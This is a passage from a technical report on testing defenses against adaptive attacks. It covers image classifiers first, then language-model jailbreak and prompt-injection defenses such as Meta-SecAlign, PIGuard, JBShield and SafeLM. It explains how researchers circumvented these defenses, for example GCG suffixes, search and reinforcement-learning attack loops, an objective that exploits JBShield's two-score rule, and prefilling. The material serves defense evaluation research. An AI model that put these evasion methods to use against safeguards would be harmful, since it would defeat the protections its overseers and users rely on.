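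Buckman and colleagues' own results suggested that their full-access attack was not working properly. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced the combined defense's accuracy to 67%, while the full-access attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so a full-access attack should never do worse. If it does, it is probably failing for technical reasons. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of this problem: a single large step may work better than many small ones, random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, or an attack may succeed less than 100% of the time even when it can alter the image without limit.

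Randomness can mask gradients too. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and they considered it computationally impossible for an attack to account for every random choice. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a random sample of those choices, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

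Testing then improved. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published guidelines that included checks for masked gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks.

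The reason is clearest in a detector by Roth and colleagues. It assumes that adversarial examples are fragile, so that a little random noise changes their class scores more than it changes those of a natural image. The developers tried an attack designed to find adversarial examples that withstand noise, but it rarely succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's test statistic into two parts:

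statistic = sensitivity to noise + confidence in the predicted class.

The developers' attack had lowered the first part but left the second abnormally high, which made the altered images detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of a natural image from another class, which made its confidence look ordinary. They also required the match to hold under noise. Their final attack fooled the classifier every time and was never detected, although the original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

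k-Winners-Take-All, another of the thirteen defenses, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so even a slight change to the input makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image. Their attack reduced the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%.

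Breaking these defenses needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often tested a new defense by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier one, without considering what the new defense required. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. They claim only that the original tests could not support the stated robustness, not that the underlying ideas are worthless. The developers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

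### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how many weaknesses an evaluation could find without tailoring its attacks to each defense. Its method, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradient. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

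One of the PGD versions also replaces the usual loss with

loss = −(z − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit),

where z is again the logit of the correct class. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated logits like those of distilled networks no longer erase the gradient.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Randomized defenses did worse, with reported figures more than 10 points too high in seven of nine tests.

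Robustness was overstated for almost all of the 49 models, but by no more than 10 points for about three quarters of them. The minority with larger errors included some of the defenses that had looked best.

| CIFAR-10 model, budget 8/255 | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reported figure | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Second-highest reported figure | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Adversarial training with extra images | 62.5% | 59.5% |
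| Plain adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |

Anyone choosing a defense by the reported figures would have picked one of the first two, both less robust than plain adversarial training. Overstating robustness unevenly does more harm than overstating it uniformly, because it changes the ranking of defenses and leads researchers to build on the wrong ideas.

RobustBench built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, with more than 120 evaluations by 2021. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. To keep the standard test reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded defenses that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization loop on each input. These features commonly stop standard attacks without adding much real robustness. The leaderboard also records any lower robustness figure that another attack produces.

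The disagreement with Tramèr and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. A standard test works well for familiar kinds of defenses, and the leaderboard leaves out many of the defenses that would need a tailored attack. The results for k-Winners-Take-All show how much more thorough attacks can lower measured robustness. One model with this defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced another version's robust accuracy to almost zero. AutoAttack now warns users when its gradient-free attack does noticeably better than its other attacks, which is the sign of trouble that Buckman and colleagues had overlooked.

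AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model it tests, but it computes new adversarial images for each one. Its fixed settings therefore don't vindicate static jailbreak benchmarks, which send every model the same prompts. The closest equivalent to AutoAttack for language models would be a fixed set of search algorithms run separately against each defense.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors can spot the altered images almost perfectly. This is a fair criticism of the budget as a model of real attacks, but it is weaker as an argument for detectors, because AutoAttack does not try to evade them. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested also did much better when the attacker ignored them.

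Recent work weakens the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so developers can no longer use the scarcity of human experts as a reason to skip adaptive tests. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* gives AI agents the description and code of an image defense and asks them to break it. In 2025 the best combination of agents broke 37% of the defenses implemented in real research code and 87% of those rewritten as textbook exercises. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised attack algorithms more effective than over thirty existing ones.

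### Testing whether the attack works

An attack can fail because the defense is robust or because the attack is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a binarization test to check whether the attack is strong enough. The test changes the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then runs the developer's own attack to see whether it finds one.

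For each test image, the procedure has four steps.

1. Generate many slightly altered copies of the image. Some lie well inside the budget and others lie exactly at its limit.
2. Pass all the copies through the defended network, leaving out its last layer, and record the internal features.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner copies from those at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
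4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image.

The new network puts the original image in one class and the copies at the limit in the other. Each of those copies is therefore an adversarial example within the budget, and a competent attack should find one of them or a similar example. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of the images. They also try random guessing with about as many attempts, because a test that guessing can pass would reveal little about the attack.

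Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original attacks on eleven of them failed it. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. One of the other two, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its original attack found the planted adversarial examples only 4% of the time because an error in the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The corrected attack passed the test perfectly and reduced the defense's robust accuracy to at most 1%.

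The remaining defense was a detector, and its developers had not accounted for the detector in their attack. An attack that took it into account reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had aimed it away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the modified network was so easy to attack that even random guessing usually succeeded. If an evaluation fails the test, its attack can't support the claim that the defense is robust, but the defense may still be robust.

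### What survived

Adversarial training is the main empirical defense to have withstood this scrutiny. Ordinary training picks the network's weights θ to minimize the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form developed by Madry and colleagues, minimizes the loss after an attacker has done its worst:

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

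PGD searches for a damaging δ for each batch of images, the network trains on the altered images, and PGD then attacks the updated network. The attack adapts to the defense throughout training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that Madry and colleagues had claimed, and AutoAttack lowered it by only three points.

Plain adversarial training still leaves more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images open to attack at the usual limit on perturbation size. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, in this case to 87%, compared with 95% for a standard network of the time. Training against one kind of alteration gives only limited protection against others.

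Certified defenses also survived, because they guarantee mathematically that no alteration within the budget will change the label. A network's true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure, which is a lower bound, and its accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. For one network trained on handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%, and their attacks left it with 93.96%. On harder images, such as those in CIFAR-10, certified robustness lagged behind what adversarial training achieved in practice.

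Both approaches improve with more data. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabeled images to the CIFAR-10 training set. They used one classifier to predict the new images' labels, then trained a robust classifier on the old and new images together. This beat the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five points against several strong attacks. Certified robustness also rose by more than five points, which is especially good evidence because a certificate doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding unlabeled images improved results by 4 to 10 points, within one point of what the same images achieved with their real labels.

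The result held up under independent attack, with AutoAttack removing only about three of the reported 62.5 points (third row of the table above). The model still led plain adversarial training by more than 15 points, although the extra images may not account for the whole lead, since the two models came from different teams.

Training on generated images can also make classifiers more robust. Gowal and colleagues did this in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), which Zimmermann and colleagues list among the variants of adversarial training that nobody had circumvented. In 2021 the third-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench also used synthetic images. Its robust accuracy was 64.58%, two points below the leader, which had used additional real images.

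It is therefore wrong to dismiss all data-centric methods, even in image classification, where the case against them comes from. But the extra images did not produce robustness by themselves, because Carmon and colleagues added them to a training method already built around an attacker or a certificate. SafeLM's recipe has neither an attacker nor a certificate, so their success is stronger evidence for adding data to worst-case training than for changing the data alone.

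### Where the analogy holds and where it is weak

As with image classifiers, a defense for a language model can block one attack without removing the weakness that the attack exploited. A developer who tests a defense by reusing GCG unchanged repeats the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found in papers that borrowed attacks from earlier work. The two fields differ more in what the attacker may do, how researchers recognize a successful attack and how the search for one works.

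An image attacker is limited to a small, precisely defined set of changes, those within ε, and this limit makes certificates possible. Text has no comparable limit, since a jailbreak need not resemble the original request. A language-model defense therefore faces a much larger set of allowed attacks and has more ways to fail. It is also harder to define what a robust model would have to withstand.

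In image classification, the correct label is known in advance, so a computer can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing two labels. Checking a jailbreak requires a judge, and an attack optimized against an automated judge may find replies that it wrongly counts as successful but that would be useless to a criminal. The attack success rate measured with an adaptive jailbreak can therefore be too high as well as too low, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

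Searching for an attack is also much harder with text. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attack on an image can follow the gradient and improve in small steps. Tokens are discrete, and replacing one word can change a model's reply unpredictably. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks use 100 steps per run, and its random search uses 5,000 queries. GCG, by the figures given earlier, needs 256,000 queries for one short suffix. Simple algorithms break image defenses better than any person could, but Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people still routinely outdo automated attacks on language models. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

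Image-classifier defenses also have no real counterpart to withholding knowledge. A classifier has to recognize dogs to do its job, so its developers can't protect it by removing dogs from the training data, but a language model can do most of its work without knowing how to make a biological weapon. The image-classifier results therefore apply most directly to methods like SafeLM, which are meant to shape behavior.

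## What adaptive attacks did to language-model defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team of fourteen that included several researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defenses for language models. Most of these defenses had been published with attack success rates (ASRs) close to zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Critics of static benchmarks have no stronger evidence about language models than this result, which Nasr and colleagues published at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

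Only two of the twelve tests involved jailbreaks. The other ten involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. The model should refuse a jailbreak request because the user is the attacker. Under prompt injection, it should ignore the hidden instructions and still carry out the user's request, which is usually legitimate.

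### The twelve defenses and the attack loop

The defenses belong to four families. The table gives the ASR of the strongest automated attack on each defense, mostly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. The benchmarks and models differ across defenses, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

| Family | Defense | How it works | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
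| Prompting | Spotlighting | Uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text | 95% or more |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Fine-tunes the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
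| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Fine-tunes the model to prefer replies that ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to flag suspicious text | 90% or more |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Uses a similar classifier, built to raise fewer false alarms | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model that reads the text can still repeat a hidden key | Over 80% |
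| Secret knowledge | MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

Each attack is a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how the defended system responds to each, and revises the most promising ones for the next round. GCG is one version of this loop. Nasr and colleagues used GCG only against RPO, where its attack success rate reached 96%.

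The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write attacks. In each session, the attacker model makes five attempts and receives the system's reply and a score after each one. Training then makes it more likely to write text like the attempts that scored well. For some defenses, the score used the target's token probabilities, so the attack sometimes needs access to more than the system's replies.

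The search attack, which involves no training, keeps a pool of earlier attempts, uses one language model to rewrite the better ones, and uses another to grade the results from 1 to 10. The grades separate near misses from hopeless attempts, which a plain record of success or failure can't do. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per scenario, but the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

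Against MELON, the search had a 76% attack success rate when the attacker knew nothing about how the defense worked, and 95% when the attacker had the paper and code.

### Defenses that retrain the model

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are the defenses most similar to data-centric methods, because they change the model's weights. Meta-SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3 70B, and the two can be compared fairly because Nasr and colleagues attacked both with the same search on the same 80 scenarios.

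| Model | Static ASR | ASR under search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3 70B with PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 31% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |

Meta-SecAlign's gain against static attacks mostly disappeared under adaptive ones. Fine-tuning lowered the static ASR by 30 points but the adaptive ASR by only four. The defense did make attacks somewhat harder, raising the median number of queries per success from 14 to 37.

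Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, found the same thing after applying the Meta-SecAlign recipe to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The static ASR fell from 99.4% to 28.9%. They then trained a separate attacker model against each version and gave it ten attempts per example. It succeeded on 97.9% of examples against the undefended model and 94.0% against the defended one, so the defense lowered the success rate by only about 4 points, compared with about 70 on the static prompts. A simpler adaptive attack had succeeded only 5.5% of the time against the defended model, less often than the static prompts, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defense look excellent.

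Meta-SecAlign can fail even against attacks that involve no optimization or search. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that such attacks had an average success rate of 45.0% on one unfamiliar dataset, compared with 1.44% for attacks that resembled Meta-SecAlign's training data.

Circuit Breakers matters most for this report's question because it is the only one of the three designed to stop jailbreaks. People had argued for some time about how weak it was. In the online discussion *breaking circuit breakers*, a commenter objected that an early attack had been tuned and tested on the same single example. That objection was reasonable for the early experiment, but it doesn't apply to the later reinforcement-learning attack, which reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench.

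PIGuard's results are harder to interpret, because the static test badly overstated the defended model's robustness but not the benefit of adding the defense. On Llama-3.3 70B with PIGuard, the ASR was 1% on the static test and 61% under the search. Compared with the undefended model, that was a drop of 34 points on the static test and 39 under the search. On GPT-5 Mini, the static test showed no benefit because both versions scored zero, while the search revealed a difference of 26 points. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Llama agent completed from 57% to 31%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their advantage if their false alarms were reduced to an acceptable number.

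### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants defeated every challenge by typing in an injection, watching the agent's reasoning and actions, and trying again.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario and the search had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two.

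Most submissions failed, but a large group of attackers can still break a defense that stops 98% of attempts. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any model, yet the participants produced 69 successful attacks.

### Separating persistence from adaptation

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a static benchmark allows and can learn from them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) shows how large the combined effect can be for leading models. In its 21 scenarios, an attacking model sees the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach. Scoring only the attacker's first turn gave an ASR of 0% to 1%, while 15 rounds with the same scenarios, models and scoring gave 8.3% to 19.0%. Pooling three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone, which suggests that even the 15-round figures are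 well below the worst case.

The November 2026 study *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* separates the two advantages. It tested jailbreak defenses on 300 HarmBench requests, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with an attacking model that had ten attempts. The study's own defense marks off the user's message, adds a safety reminder, and has the model check its reply before releasing it.

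| Model | Test | Undefended | Layered defense | Drop in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Static | 34.0% | 9.7% | 24.3 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ten attempts | 74.3% | 45.0% | 29.3 | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Static | 21.7% | 4.0% | 17.7 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten attempts | 47.7% | 11.7% | 36.0 | 75% |

In a test on 100 requests to Qwen, the attacker could not see the model's replies and was told only that each attempt had failed. It still succeeded on 70 requests against the undefended model, compared with 72 when it could see the replies. Against the layered defense, it succeeded on 41 instead of 48. Most of the increase over the static test therefore came from retrying with new prompts. The attacker also had no information about which defense it faced, so these figures reflect what a persistent attacker can do more than what one who has studied the defense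 can do.

On both models in the table, the defense lowered ASR by more percentage points under the harder test than under the static one, which complicates the critics' case. But it removed a smaller proportion of successful attacks under the harder test, and on Qwen that proportion fell by almost half. The static benchmark therefore overstated the gain only if a developer reports it as a proportion.

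Static results can also mislead someone choosing between defenses. On Llama, a simple safety reminder and Spotlighting looked about equally good on the fixed prompts, with attack success rates of 8.0% and 7.0%. With ten attempts, the attacker succeeded on 16.3% of requests against the reminder and 31.3% against Spotlighting. AdvBench and JailbreakBench had been set aside earlier because the undefended models already refused almost everything in them, leaving little room for a defense to show an improvement.

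*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found a comparable gap in jailbreak guards. Guards that almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in about a third of episodes when the attacker could adapt.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared seven existing prompt-injection defenses and an undefended model under static attacks and six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful attack on each succeeded an average of 21.7% of the time when static and 41.8% when adaptive. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign had some of the lowest rates under static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50.0% of the time.

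The static tests covered 420 cases and the adaptive tests only 40, which the team chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them. The rise in ASR therefore reflects both stronger attacks and easier targets. Comparing each defense with the undefended model on the same cases is safer. PIGuard lowered the average ASR from 33.3% to 3.3% under static attacks, but under adaptive attacks its average was 33.8%, slightly worse than the 32.1% with no defense. Meta-SecAlign lowered the average ASR by 30 percentage points under static attacks and 20 under adaptive ones.

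PIGuard failed completely in this study but partly succeeded in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The false alarms may explain the difference. Here, PIGuard did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, so it was probably blocking much less than in those tests.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

The attackers in most of these studies worked from replies and scores. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, instead had full access to the defense and built an attack around its decision rule. JBShield is a jailbreak detector that reads the model's activations. It computes one score for how toxic a prompt looks and another for how much it looks like a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if

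toxic score ≥ T₁ and jailbreak score ≥ T₂.

JBShield's developers tested an adaptive version of GCG on Llama-3-8B and reported an ASR of 0%, but did not describe the attack's loss function in detail. Derya and Sunar noticed that an attacker needs to lower only one of the detector's two scores, the toxic score or the jailbreak score. They changed GCG's objective so that the suffix would weaken the model's tendency to refuse and also keep the toxic score low. The jailbreak score stayed high on every prompt, but a high jailbreak score alone does not trigger the detector. The attack reached an ASR of 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against a version of JBShield that also adjusts the model's activations.

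Both percentages exclude requests for which the search never produced a suffix. Of all 100 requests, the attack succeeded on 47 and 27, respectively. A simpler version that only lowered the toxic score also succeeded on 47 of 100 against the detector. The flaw in the decision rule therefore seems to explain most of the attack's success.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses a refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations align with this direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares this profile with those of ordinary requests and calculates

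score = min(distance to harmless profiles, distance to harmful profiles).

A high score triggers the alarm. A plain harmful request can pass because the model should refuse it anyway. A prompt manipulated to weaken refusal tends to resemble neither plain harmful requests nor harmless ones.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its settings. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The attacker faced a conflict because the changes that weakened refusal also made the profile look abnormal.

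This is a much better test than the original test of JBShield, but it covers only one model and one kind of attack. RTV detected only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, an attack that has a language model write fluent jailbreaks, even though nobody had adapted those prompts to RTV. An attacker who knew about RTV would presumably start with prompts like these rather than with suffixes.

### Replies and defenses that held up better

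*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) acknowledges that adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, despite its single-digit static ASR. The team includes creators of both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign and one of the researchers who broke them. They blame two features of the training for the vulnerability.

One is that Meta-SecAlign learned from weak, fixed attack templates. The other is its training objective, which teaches the model to prefer a good reply (one that does the user's task) to a bad one (one that obeys the injection). It measures progress against the undefended model by

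margin = log [P(good | injected) / P₀(good | injected)] − log [P(bad | injected) / P₀(bad | injected)],

where P is the model in training and P₀ the undefended model. Training pushes this margin up and eases off once it is large. If the injection fools P₀, then P₀ gives the bad reply a high probability, and the new model can get a large margin just by being somewhat less gullible. Chen and colleagues replaced P₀(· | injected) with P₀(· | clean), the undefended model's probabilities for the same text without the injection. The standard of comparison is then a model that never saw the attack, and training continues until the new model behaves much more like it.

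They also generated up to 240 attacks for each training example and trained on the strongest. With 800 attempts per task, the search attack by Nasr and colleagues had an ASR of 8.8% against the rebuilt model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The highest ASR against the rebuilt model across three adaptive attacks was 13.3%. The rebuilt model also did about as well as the undefended model on nine tests of ordinary ability.

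Peng and colleagues, from the same group, got similar protection by scoring each token of a reply separately. The trained attacker that had beaten Meta-SecAlign 94.0% of the time had an ASR of 9.0% against their model. On AgentDojo's static attack, the two defenses had almost identical ASRs, 5.5% and 4.7%. Another defense, from He and colleagues, kept the ASR of all six of their adaptive attacks below 10% by training on varied attacks and rewarding the model for checking that each action served the user's request.

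These results weaken any claim that adaptive attackers always win. But they are recent, and many image-classifier defenses passed their developers' adaptive tests and later failed against adaptive attacks by other researchers.

Other defenses work outside the model by restricting what an agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one such system, Progent, had an ASR of 2.6% under an adaptive attack and 4.2% under the standard attack. The paper warns that its adaptive attack may have been weak, and the lower ASR supports that possibility.

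Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defenses, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. An injection cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attack would certainly have failed in most of their scenarios. These defenses suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do. Still, leaving them out means the twelve defenses tested were not a representative sample of those available in 2025.

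### Whether the results transfer to pretraining

None of the twelve defenses works through pretraining data. Three change the model's weights, all by fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining. To apply the result to SafeLM, a critic needs a further argument about what pretraining changes.

The argument for transfer is that refusal is a learned response to an input the attacker controls. To defeat a method that shapes behavior, the attacker only has to find an input that doesn't trigger the refusal. Derya and Sunar cite work on 13 open chat models which found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Removing that direction stops the model from refusing, and GCG suffixes work by suppressing it. If safety pretraining produces the same kind of refusal, the attacker has the same target no matter how early the model learned to refuse.

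SafeLM's training involved no attacker, which strengthens this argument. He et al. tested how much this matters for prompt injection by training the same model on different attacks. The adaptive ASR was 50.0% after training on static attacks alone, 17.5% with varied attacks from an automated red team, and 7.5% with their full method. These rates come from only 40 cases, but the differences are large. The results suggest that a safety dataset needs to cover many ways of asking as well as many harmful topics.

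These results might not transfer, because pretraining may produce a different kind of refusal. The 13 models were ordinary chat models, which learn to refuse mainly in post-training. A model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens with refusals and warnings throughout might connect harm with many features of a request, and an attacker would then have to suppress all of them at once. One of the two faults in Meta-SecAlign also has no counterpart in pretraining, since a model trained from scratch has no undefended version to constrain it. The other fault, training on a fixed set of examples, applies equally to SafeLM.

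The argument against transfer is much stronger for methods that withhold knowledge. The attacks in this section change which reply a model gives, but they can't make it recall facts it never learned. In that respect, data filtering resembles the planning defenses that Nasr and colleagues excluded, because it removes something the attack needs, in this case facts that the attacker would first have to supply.

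Results from other defenses are a better guide to the ASR that SafeLM and similar methods would have under adaptive attack than to how much these methods would still reduce ASR. Fine-tuned defenses with static ASRs as low as SafeLM's 8.4% have repeatedly had adaptive ASRs above 90%, so we should expect a determined attacker to succeed against SafeLM far more than 8.4% of the time. The reduction is harder to predict because Meta-SecAlign lost nearly all of its advantage under strong attack, while the layered defense kept a substantial one. Safety pretraining could follow either pattern, which researchers can test by attacking SafeLM's public checkpoints.

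## Attacks on refusal learned during pretraining

Several teams have attacked SafeLM and models trained on similar data. GCG and prefilling work about as well against SafeLM with ordinary decoding as against a conventionally trained model of the same size. SafeLM keeps a clear advantage after harmless fine-tuning, but the advantage shrinks as fine-tuning data becomes more harmful. Almost nobody has designed an attack specifically for a safety-pretrained model, so the worst-case ASR is probably higher than the published figures.

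### Standard and defense-specific attacks

GCG is a standard optimized attack because it uses the same objective against every model, whereas a defense-specific attack changes the objective to account for whatever the defense has added.

A good example comes from a post-training method closely related to safety pretraining. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained models to write a special reset token when their own reply turned harmful. The token discards the reply and the model starts again. Ordinary GCG takes no account of this, so it may find a suffix that gets the model to begin complying, only for the model to throw the reply away. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked their defense with a modified objective,

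loss = −log P(harmful reply | request + suffix) + penalty for likely resets.

The penalty applies at every position in the reply where the probability of a reset exceeds a small threshold. If the model still resets, the attack takes the text before the reset as its new target and runs again. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), which trains a model to back up by a chosen number of tokens, reused this attack alongside ordinary GCG, so defense-specific tests of this kind are clearly practical.

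Attacks tailored to a model's architecture can also change the result. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a separate input channel that controls what its text is about. When they tried to cancel this control with soft prompts, which are optimized vectors used in place of words, it kept 81% of its measured strength. An attack that also optimized a set of vectors specific to this architecture removed most of the control. This attack was better targeted, but it also had more access to the model, because those vectors feed directly into 14 of its layers.

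### Starting the safety data earlier or later

If early safety training makes refusal deeper, a model that gets safety data from the start should resist GCG better than one that gets it late or never. Sam and colleagues could check this because they pretrained several 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 600 billion tokens of SafeLM's data. They introduced the rewritten documents and refusal dialogues after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the tokens, and one version of the experiment also included harmfulness tags. Before that point, the models saw only the safest documents. The 0% model follows SafeLM's recipe, and the 100% model saw none of this safety data during pretraining. All the models then had the same instruction tuning, which included refusals.

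With ordinary decoding, the success of GCG "does not noticeably change" with the point in pretraining at which safety data starts. This includes the 100% model, which trained on refusals and explanations from the first token but gained no noticeable protection against GCG beyond what filtering and post-training already provided. An earlier start also means more safety data in total, which makes timing hard to separate from quantity in the other results, but neither made a visible difference here.

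The results were different with SafeBeam, where the models that started at 20% or 60% were significantly more robust to GCG than the other two. On the static benchmarks, also with SafeBeam, the 0% model had the lowest ASR as a base model, after instruction tuning and after fine-tuning on school mathematics. A developer who chose a schedule by static ASR would therefore have picked a model that was easier to jailbreak with GCG.

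But the attack did not target SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues optimized each suffix to make a one-word compliant opening likely, and the objective had no term for the harmfulness tag or the beam search. They computed the suffixes for ordinary decoding and then tested them on SafeBeam, much as Carlini and Wagner first tested detectors with images computed for an unprotected network. A defense-specific attack would try to make the model rate harmful continuations as less risky than harmless ones, so that SafeBeam kept them. Nobody knows whether a delayed start would still help against such an attack.

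The paper's introduction describes the gain against GCG without limiting it to SafeBeam, but the results support the gain only when SafeBeam is used. This matters because an attacker who has the weights can leave SafeBeam out.

### SafeLM under GCG and prefilling

*Beyond Safe Data* reports the most direct attacks on the released SafeLM. The team compared it with two models of its own, both with the same architecture and 1.7 billion parameters. The baseline was pretrained in the ordinary way on educational web pages, then post-trained with refusals. The other used the team's method, Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP), in which the model regularly judges the safety of its own text. All three had ASRs close to zero on direct harmful requests, so a static test would have shown almost no difference between them.

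For the prefilling attack, the team took 330 harmful requests and started each reply with the first few characters of a harmful answer. It ran GCG on two lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and DirectHarm4. It scored the replies in two ways. The non-refusal rate is the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase, and the unsafe compliance rate is the share that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified as complying or tending to comply.

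| Attack | Measure | Baseline | SafeLM | SRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Non-refusal | 91.92% | 95.76% | 10.91% |
| Prefilling | Unsafe compliance | 64.24% | 60.91% | 7.47% |
| GCG on DirectHarm4 | Non-refusal | 89.93% | 79.45% | 7.93% |
| GCG on DirectHarm4 | Unsafe compliance | 21.19% | 24.89% | 2.89% |
| GCG on AdvBench | Non-refusal | 33.93% | 55.56% | 3.37% |
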